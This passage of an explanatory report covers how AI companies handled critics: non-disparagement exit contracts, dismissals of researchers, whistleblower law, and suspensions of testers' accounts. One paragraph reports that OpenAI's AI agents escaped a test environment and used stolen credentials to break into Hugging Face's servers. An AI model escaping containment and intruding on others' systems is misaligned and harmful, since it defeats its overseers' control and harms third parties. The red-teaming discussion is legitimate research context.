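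Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. In some emails, apparently to people who had left after it began issuing equity, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Other emails, including the one to Barnes, released people from the bans on disparagement and on recruiting OpenAI's staff, but not from the rest of the contract.

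Mowshowitz doubted that the release was binding, because OpenAI had signed no new contracts and a company can change its intentions. He probably worried too much about lawsuits, since a court would be unlikely to punish someone for relying on OpenAI's written assurance. His concern about share sales is harder to dismiss, because the memo left OpenAI with the power to decide who could sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change. Mowshowitz pointed out that this was not a promise to people who refuse to sign or who criticize the company.

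### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. On July 1, they sent its chairman a follow-up letter. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported the main allegations. According to the letter, OpenAI made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities, and its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

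SEC rules forbid companies even to threaten to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who wants to report a violation, so the whistleblowers didn't have to show that OpenAI had punished anyone. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper contract and to make it tell past and current employees about their rights. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

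There is little public record of what followed. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but that the agency would not confirm a complaint existed. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Kwon promised five senators on July 31 that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

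The next day Senator Charles Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, asked Altman to provide by August 15 the revised contracts, every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation. His staff had already asked for documents twice in July and received none, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline, or whether the SEC ever opened an investigation.

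### Confidentiality agreements and mutual clauses

A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism of the company, even when the speaker relies only on public facts. A former employee who reads OpenAI's published safety report and calls the testing inadequate breaks a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement. A confidentiality agreement protects information whether or not it reflects badly on the company, so he would break one by telling a reporter that an unreleased model did very well on its tests.

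Almost every technology company has good reasons to use confidentiality agreements, since staff know trade secrets and customers' data. OpenAI left these agreements in place when it released former employees from non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, and they may silence people more than the clauses did. Barnes wrote that fear of a financial penalty for disparagement had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's careers, and researchers' wish to look neutral were bigger obstacles. Barnes is only one person, and she had already sold her equity, but she had less reason than most to play down the clause after OpenAI released her from it.

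In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Such clauses are common when two sides settle a dispute, and a person who expects the company to attack her reputation may want one. OpenAI's exception for these clauses makes some sense, because releasing only the employee would leave the company bound by its own promise. Mowshowitz thought that Dario Amodei and other senior people who left OpenAI might have negotiated such terms. OpenAI hasn't said how many people the exception covers. Some mutual clauses may not have been negotiated at all, since a company can include its own promise in a standard form.

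### Whether an unused threat is retaliation

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no former employee is publicly known to have lost any. Some people would still call the exit terms retaliation, because the threat to cancel equity did harm by itself. Employees had to find lawyers in a hurry and could no longer count on money they had earned. The threat would easily meet the *Burlington Northern* test of harm, since the risk of losing a million dollars would dissuade almost anyone from complaining. OpenAI also threatened to treat people who would not promise silence worse than people who would.

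But retaliation has to be a response to criticism, and OpenAI gave the contract to departing employees regardless of what they thought of the company. "That's true for everyone," its representative wrote to the employee who wanted more time. Even the man OpenAI threatened to exclude from share sales had only declined to sign and asked for legal advice. Calling all this retaliation would also mislead anyone judging the risk of speaking out, because several hundred people may have signed these contracts, and counting each of them as a victim of retaliation would make punishment look far more common than it was.

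The exit terms are therefore better described as deterrence than as retaliation, because OpenAI's documents show that the company made the threat, but there is no sign that it carried the threat out.

The terms are serious even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, because a successful threat keeps the public from hearing criticism that it would at least have heard before any punishment. The lack of cancellations is also weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. If nearly everyone signed and then kept quiet, OpenAI would have had few people to punish, and the record would look the same whether it was bluffing or prepared to cancel their units.

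Kokotajlo's case is the closest evidence of what happened to employees who refused to sign. He refused and talked about it, and OpenAI said he lost nothing. But reporters were already asking about the policy when OpenAI said this, so his case doesn't show what would have happened to someone who quietly refused in 2022.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the company had asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been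 removing them since June 1.

McCandlish at first said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Neel Nanda published the text of his own agreement, which plainly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. He had signed it when he left Anthropic in 2022 after six months. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic wasn't denying that it had offered confidential clauses, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

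Nanda's agreement was milder than OpenAI's in most other ways. He had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid him cash he would not otherwise have received. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. The clause bound both sides and let him report crimes and make disclosures protected by British law. In 2024 he asked to be released from it, and Anthropic agreed. He was still broadly a fan of the company, but he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak when he signed.

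Many American companies use severance agreements with both non-disparagement and secrecy clauses, so Anthropic's clauses look like ordinary business conduct, unlike OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic's ethics, reports critics' argument that the company backed down only after people had attacked OpenAI for a similar practice. The dates fit, since June 1 came two weeks after Piper's first report. McCandlish also at first promised only that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the old clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Former employees couldn't be sure they were free to make other criticisms unless they asked for a full release, as Nanda had.

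### Meta and other companies

Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, who had signed it in her 2017 severance agreement. When she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, Meta went to arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. Meta was enforcing a contract, but it did so because she had criticized the company, so its action counts as documented retaliation even if it was lawful. Her book is mostly about Facebook as a social network, so the case is limited evidence of how Meta treats people who criticize its AI.

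Much less is known about exit contracts at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some or all may use similar clauses, and if the clauses are secret, the people who signed them can't say so. *A Right to Warn*, a 2024 letter, addresses AI companies in general. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the letter, told Business Insider that OpenAI's agreements were among the reasons for its demands.

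### Who is free to speak in 2025 and 2026

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated in mid-2024 that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's contract. Only five, including Barnes, had publicly said that the company had released them. Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger said they were not bound, because they had refused to sign the contract or had never received it. Several others who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise on policy also said they had not signed.

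The post proposed that former employees who were free to criticize OpenAI say so, which would help readers identify other former employees who were bound not to. This would work like a "warrant canary", a statement some internet companies publish that they have never received a secret government demand for data, and delete if they receive one. The post's greatest concern was people in government AI safety institutes and outside testing groups, who might have to judge OpenAI's models while bound not to criticize the company.

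Silence is weak evidence that a former employee is still bound by a non-disparagement clause, though. One former employee received a release from the ban on criticism but noticed that he still wasn't allowed to mention that the ban had existed. He said nothing in public until he had asked for and received OpenAI's permission. Others may not have asked, or may have had nothing they wanted to say.

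At least a dozen former employees openly opposed OpenAI's restructuring or criticized its subpoenas in 2025, and none is known to have lost equity for it.

OpenAI is not known to have brought the clauses back, but outsiders learned of the old ones only after about five years, and a new secret clause could stay hidden just as long. Anthropic has gone further in writing, promising in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and not to make such terms secret. But the company can rewrite that policy by itself, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so a former employee would be safer with the same promise in her own contract.

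No general US law bans these clauses. California lets departing employees discuss workplace conduct that they have reason to believe is unlawful, even if they signed a non-disparagement clause. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 against severance terms that make ordinary employees give up their labor rights, but its decision doesn't protect most managers. Whistleblower laws such as SB 53 cover certain reports about serious risks. A former employee who signed such a clause may have none of these protections if her only criticism is that the company released a lawful product too early.

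If OpenAI did restore the threat, it could now affect more departing employees. New employees used to have to wait before any of their equity vested, so those who left early had no vested equity to lose. OpenAI ended this waiting period, by then six months long, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

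## Dismissal of researchers who criticized their own companies

When an AI company dismisses an employee who criticized it, the company can often cite a rule that the employee broke, or came close enough to breaking for the company to claim a breach. Employees usually need documents to show that a company handles safety badly, and confidentiality rules restrict copying those documents or showing them to outsiders.

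Proof that an employee broke a rule doesn't establish why the company dismissed them. Suppose a hundred employees have each shown a draft to a friend outside the company, and the company searches the messages of only the five who have criticized it. It will then dismiss all five for real violations. Comparing them with the other ninety-five would expose the selective enforcement, but nobody outside the company can identify those employees. Most US employers also don't need a particular reason to dismiss someone, so they can explain as little as they like.

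### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper they wrote with several co-authors, argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from the text they learn from, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google was then building such models into its search engine. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

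Gebru answered that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had objected and how they had reached their decision, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group, describing how managers had treated her and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. On December 2 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

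Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

The two-week rule does little to explain what happened. Her colleagues published figures from Google's records that they said showed researchers often submitted papers at the last minute. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had only checked his papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review. If they were right, Google held this paper to a standard that it didn't apply to others.

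The best evidence of motive is the message in which Google ended Gebru's job. Google wrote that she had to leave immediately, sooner than she had proposed, because "certain aspects" of her email to colleagues on the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". It didn't say which aspects, and a company might tolerate a manager's complaints but object to her telling staff to stop doing assigned work.

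The immediate dismissal was probably retaliation. It is less clear whether Gebru would have stayed at Google without the email, because she had offered to leave if the company refused her conditions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized a week later for the distrust her departure had caused and promised a review. Google changed some of its procedures in February 2021 but didn't publish the review's findings.

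Mitchell publicly defended Gebru and accused Google of discrimination. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19. It said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company, in breach of its code of conduct and security policies. News reports said she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity.

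Google said an automatic security system had locked Mitchell's account after detecting the transfer of thousands of files. If so, the lockout was ordinary business conduct, because the system would have locked any employee's account for the same transfer. People at Google decided to dismiss her a month later, and it is unclear whether that decision was retaliation. Many companies would dismiss an employee who broke their rules by sending thousands of files outside the company. But Mitchell was collecting evidence against Google when she broke its rules, and Google has never said how it treats employees who copy as many files for a harmless reason.

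### Sam Altman and Helen Toner

Toner's case is clearer because it involved no breach of rules. In October 2023 she was on OpenAI's board and was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That month she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back an early version of Claude and said that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to cut corners.

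Altman complained to her and then tried to remove her from the board. In an email to colleagues that the New York Times described, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". He thought the paper was especially harmful because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI at the time.

Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had lied to other directors to turn them against her. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), for example, Altman told board member Ilya Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board, but McCauley had not said that. A person familiar with Altman's views told The New Yorker that he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board.

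In a sworn pretrial deposition in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said that he too had thought the paper a strange thing for a director to write. He had led the effort to fire Altman, so he had little reason to flatter him. Directors usually settle their disagreements in private, but OpenAI's directors then ran a nonprofit with a duty to the public, and Toner was doing her ordinary academic work.

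Altman's attempt to remove Toner is probable retaliation, and close to documented. Everyone who has described it, including his own side, says he tried, and his email shows what he objected to. But the admission came through an unnamed person, and the attempt failed. Toner left the board in November 2023 under the agreement that brought Altman back. Her part in firing him explains her departure much better than the paper does.

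### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. By his account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

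OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, along with a colleague, Pavel Izmailov. The press reported that the company suspected both of leaking. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that the supposed leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said that this was common at OpenAI, and that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

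He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Neither side has published a document that would show who is right.

If his account of that conversation is accurate, the case is documented retaliation, because someone speaking for the company admitted that the memo made the punishment worse. According to thezvi, the investigators also asked Aschenbrenner about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. A company might ask some of this to find out why an employee had leaked, but his views on safety had nothing to do with whether a document was confidential.

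Almost all of this comes from Aschenbrenner, who had reason to present himself as the victim. Izmailov's dismissal gives OpenAI some support, since he wasn't known for criticizing its security, but nobody outside the company knows whether the two had done the same thing. Aschenbrenner's dismissal is therefore ambiguous, but the warning OpenAI gave him earlier looks worse for the company, because by his account it punished him just for telling the board about a problem that the board was supposed to oversee.

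### Ryan Beiermeister and Devin Kim

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan Altman had announced in October 2025 to let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations with adults. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said its decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

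Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. In *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, Landymore calls the dismissal "shady" and reports that it followed a leave of absence.

The case is ambiguous and is weak evidence of retaliation. A complaint of discrimination is an ordinary reason to dismiss an executive, and this one came from a colleague, which makes it less likely that the company invented it. The main evidence for retaliation is that she disagreed with a product plan a few months before she lost her job, but product-policy executives routinely disagree with product plans. The findings of OpenAI's investigation would matter a great deal, as would whether the company had kept other executives after similar complaints.

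Kim, a former engineer at Musk's xAI, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, trying to build guardrails into Grok made him a target for the company's leaders. Kim now runs a think tank on AI safety.

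A Russian report, Ferra.ru's *Инженера компании Маска уволили за предупреждение о риске ИИ* (2026), adds that xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, just before he was due to give its leadership a presentation on safety. If the court record confirms this, the timing would be more telling than usual, because the dismissal would have stopped a specific criticism from reaching them. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and xAI's reason for dismissing him isn't public. The case is ambiguous for now, but it is the one most likely to become clearer, since his lawyers can demand xAI's internal messages in discovery.

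### The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

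Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang was a program manager. None was known for attacking OpenAI in public before the dismissals. They might have annoyed the company by helping with an outside audit of an embarrassing failure and by insisting that it keep its most advanced models easy to monitor.

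OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization, according to the first press report, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarizes. After the researchers published a letter in their defense on October 8, OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't describe the violations.

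The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says it told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says it accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. This leaves open whether she used the access after she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

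The reasons given for the dismissals differed from person to person, which could mean either that an investigation found several separate breaches or that the company had decided to get rid of a group and looked for something to hold against each member. The timing fits both explanations. On September 1 The Information published an article about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model, and the researchers deny having been its source. A company would have started searching about then whether it wanted to find a leaker or to punish the people who had worked with METR.

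The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI has not ended the work. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations would examine its models and monitoring systems from inside the company, under rules that provide for talks with employees. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed Korbak out of hostility to METR itself. The announcement is weaker evidence of OpenAI's attitude in September, because by November weeks of bad publicity had given the company good reason to look open.

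These dismissals are ambiguous, and OpenAI could best clarify them by telling each researcher in writing which rule they broke. An employee whose job is to give information to auditors can't easily tell what is forbidden if the company says only that they shared it in the wrong way.

### Critics who kept their jobs

About 2,700 Google employees signed a petition in support of Gebru, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people over sit-ins at its offices against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted work, but some of them said they had only watched. The next month, some 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations, and none are known to have been dismissed for it. Google seems to have tolerated large numbers of critics as long as they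 only signed petitions or letters.

*A Right to Warn*, a 2024 letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, gives more mixed evidence. Neel Nanda signed it under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he continued to lead a research team there. However, the letter criticized AI companies in general, so he wasn't making a specific accusation against his employer. All four signers who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

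In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that one colleague who agreed held a senior position. Anthropic isn't known to have punished either of them, but Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, and dismissing someone for agreeing with him would have brought the company very bad publicity. An employee who makes the same point in a meeting doesn't have the protection of that public attention.

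Joshua Achiam kept his job at OpenAI after publicly objecting to its subpoenas in October 2025. Early in 2026 the company disbanded the mission alignment team he led, moved its seven employees to other teams and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By mid-August he had left the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among several people who recently left OpenAI's safety and alignment work, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

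Achiam's case shows no sign of retaliation. His new title could be read as a polite way to take away his staff, but OpenAI had broken up two other teams with similar work in 2024, the superalignment team and one that advised on readiness for advanced AI, so breaking up his wasn't unusual. The change also came months after his post. Nobody has publicly connected the two, and the reason he left isn't public.

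These examples make it unlikely that AI companies dismiss everyone who criticizes them. They are weaker evidence about the risk to someone in Korbak's or Aschenbrenner's position, because signing a petition breaks no rule and reveals no secret. Those two men handled confidential information that made their companies look bad.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 1, 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing an employee for reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

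SB 53 shifts the burden of proof when a company may have had mixed motives. An employee has to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons without the report. This is a higher standard than the *Mt. Healthy* test, which requires only a preponderance of the evidence. A company that relied on a minor breach of confidentiality would have to show that it dismisses people for such breaches.

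But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. The report must concern either a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53.

Those limits would have excluded most of the people in this section, even if the law had existed in time. Gebru's paper was about bias, energy use and misleading text. Toner was a director, and Beiermeister's objection concerned sexual content. Aschenbrenner would have had a better claim, since stolen models could plausibly cause a catastrophe and he took his concerns to the board. Korbak and Balesni did the kind of work the law covers, and OpenAI dismissed them after it took effect. SB 53 might protect warnings they gave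 their managers, but it wouldn't cover information they gave METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

An older California law protects employees in any industry who report to the government or a supervisor what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It does not cover an employee who warns about something dangerous but legal. Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so his suit has to rely on older laws like this one.

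The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of that gap. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors anywhere in the United States who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, whether or not the danger is catastrophic. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue to get their jobs back and receive double back pay, even if their contracts required arbitration. The bill appears not to have advanced beyond committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

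The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, shareholders and company directors as well as employees. A European director in Toner's position would be eligible for protection if she reported a breach of the law. If a whistleblower suffers harm after a report, courts presume that the employer retaliated unless it proves otherwise. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, such as those made after the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

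There is little sign so far that AI workers have used these laws. No retaliation suit under SB 53 is publicly known, although the law's first year isn't over. California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for confidential tips in November 2025.

All of these laws protect people who learned of a problem through their work. An evaluator with a contract might qualify under the European rules. A watchdog group such as the Midas Project doesn't qualify, and neither does a tester who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary customer account.

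## Suspended accounts of researchers who test models

A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary customer account can lose the account for testing properly. To learn whether a chatbot will help someone harass an ex-partner, she has to ask it to, and she has to ask many times, because a model may refuse one request and comply with another that means the same thing. The company's usage policy, which is part of every customer's contract, usually forbids such requests whatever the reason. The company may therefore close her account and, in principle, could sue her.

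### How companies enforce their rules

Companies with millions of users can't read every conversation, so they use software to score requests and replies for signs of forbidden content. A high score may only lead to a blocked reply. If an account keeps producing high scores, the company may send a warning and later suspend the account, sometimes after an employee has reviewed it. The software can't reliably detect why somebody made a request, so a tester who sends 500 versions of a threatening message will have a worse record than most real harassers, who send only a few.

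According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, attempts to get around safety filters are a common reason for a warning, and continued violations can lead to permanent account closure. The page mentions no exception for research. Users can appeal through a link in the email or an online form.

Companies have good reasons to scan for misuse. In June 2025 OpenAI's scans led it to ban a user whom Canadian police accused eight months later of killing eight people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Even a real scientist may be misusing a model. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes life-science researchers who concealed their location and the purpose of their work.

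Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, one for every nine or ten appeals. The total includes people who broke Anthropic's rules on where Claude is available, and the company doesn't say how many of the banned users were researchers.

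Some suspensions are mistakes. In June 2026 OpenAI blamed a bug for wrongly suspending accounts and began restoring them, as *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* reports. A doctoral candidate who studies the security of language models has also publicly complained that OpenAI banned them by mistake and that its automated support system made it impossible to reach a person. The candidate did not suggest that the ban was related to criticism.

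### What researchers found in 2024

In the best-known study of the problem, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. The paper has 23 authors, many of whom test models themselves. They checked, among other things, whether each company explained how it enforced its rules, gave users a reason when it blocked them, and let them appeal. They also looked for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a model in good faith and follow set rules.

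| Company | Explained its enforcement | Gave some reason for a block | Offered an appeal | Safe harbor, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Security research and some research on model safety |
| Google | No | Partly | No | None |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Security research only, at its own discretion |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Yes | None |
| Meta | No | No | No | Security research only, at its own discretion |
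| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | None |
| Cohere | No | No | No | Allowed stress testing, but made no explicit legal promise |

In 2024, a tester could lose her account at any of these companies without learning which request had caused it, and the authors found no way to appeal at four of them. Some of this has since changed; Anthropic, for example, now accepts appeals.

Longpre and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They described only one case, at Midjourney, and withheld most details of the others to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their evidence came from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They acknowledged that the sample was imperfect because it left out people who had been too worried to start testing.

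There is little reason to doubt the suspensions happened, but nobody outside the group can check whether the suspended researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had published anything or how many requests they had sent. The paper also says that enforcement was often lax, which doesn't fit a company seeking out critics. The public evidence shows no sign that those suspensions were retaliation.

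Researchers who run downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 2 on their own computers have no account that a company can suspend. But Llama 2's license ended a user's right to use the model if the user relied on its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

### Midjourney, Reid Southen and Gary Marcus

Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 he found that a test version of Midjourney's image generator produced near copies of frames from well-known films when given short, simple prompts. He posted the results on X and accused the company of using copyrighted work without a license.

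Midjourney revoked Southen's access and erased his history the same day, according to Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, who called it retaliation at the time. Southen opened a new account, reported more results and lost that account too. He and Marcus then investigated together for two weeks. They found hundreds of recognizable characters from films and games, some of which appeared even when the prompt named neither the character nor the film. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those as well and kept his subscription fees.

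Midjourney also changed its terms. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, January 2024) reported that just before Christmas the company had forbidden customers to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property rights, threatening legal action or a permanent ban. Someone testing whether the model copies films could easily break that rule. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) described a different passage as new. In that passage, Midjourney threatened to recover its costs from users who knowingly infringed. Marcus and Southen don't list it among the changes, and it may be older.

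Midjourney had an ordinary reason to object, because Southen was making a great many images that film studios could sue it over. The later bans are easier to explain than the first, since companies often close new accounts opened by people they have already banned.

But other users posted images like Southen's on X, and The Decoder's reporter used the same method to generate and publish pictures of Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings*. None of them is known to have lost an account, though some may have made far fewer images than Southen did, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Southen lost his account within a day of publishing, apparently without a warning or an explanation, and Midjourney then rewrote its rules to cover what he had done. The first ban was probably retaliation, though the new rule was only a threat.

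### Tim Boucher's account

Midjourney closed another researcher's account a few weeks later. Boucher, an independent AI researcher, wrote on Medium in January 2024 that the new version sometimes produced nude images of women when nobody had asked for them. On February 1, The Debrief, a technology site, published an article about his findings. Boucher told Thalen (*Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*) that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours later. He said he had gone public because Midjourney's only contact channels were a billing email address and a chat server with about 17 million users.

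Boucher had images on his account that broke Midjourney's guidelines, which prohibited nudity. But Midjourney also acknowledged in the guidelines that prompts would occasionally produce such images by accident, and asked users to delete them. A permanent ban seems a harsh response to something the company had told users to expect. Boucher had also made and posted the images weeks earlier, so a filter that detected them should have acted then.

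Midjourney's staff may simply have learned about the images from the article, in which case they might have banned anyone whose nude images appeared in the press. Thalen also reports that Midjourney banned a user in July 2023 for making pictures of politicians cheating on their spouses. But that user wanted to draw attention to misinformation, so the case doesn't show how Midjourney treated users who weren't trying to make a point. Midjourney didn't answer Thalen's questions. Boucher's ban was probably retaliation too, but the evidence is weaker than in Southen's case because Boucher is the only source for the date of the ban and the rule against nudity already existed.

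There is no similar publicly known case of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google suspending an individual tester soon after that person published criticism. Many researchers have published embarrassing findings about these companies' models and kept their accounts. Some suspensions may have gone unreported, however, because a researcher who needed the account back would have had good reason not to complain.

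### OpenAI's warnings about hidden reasoning

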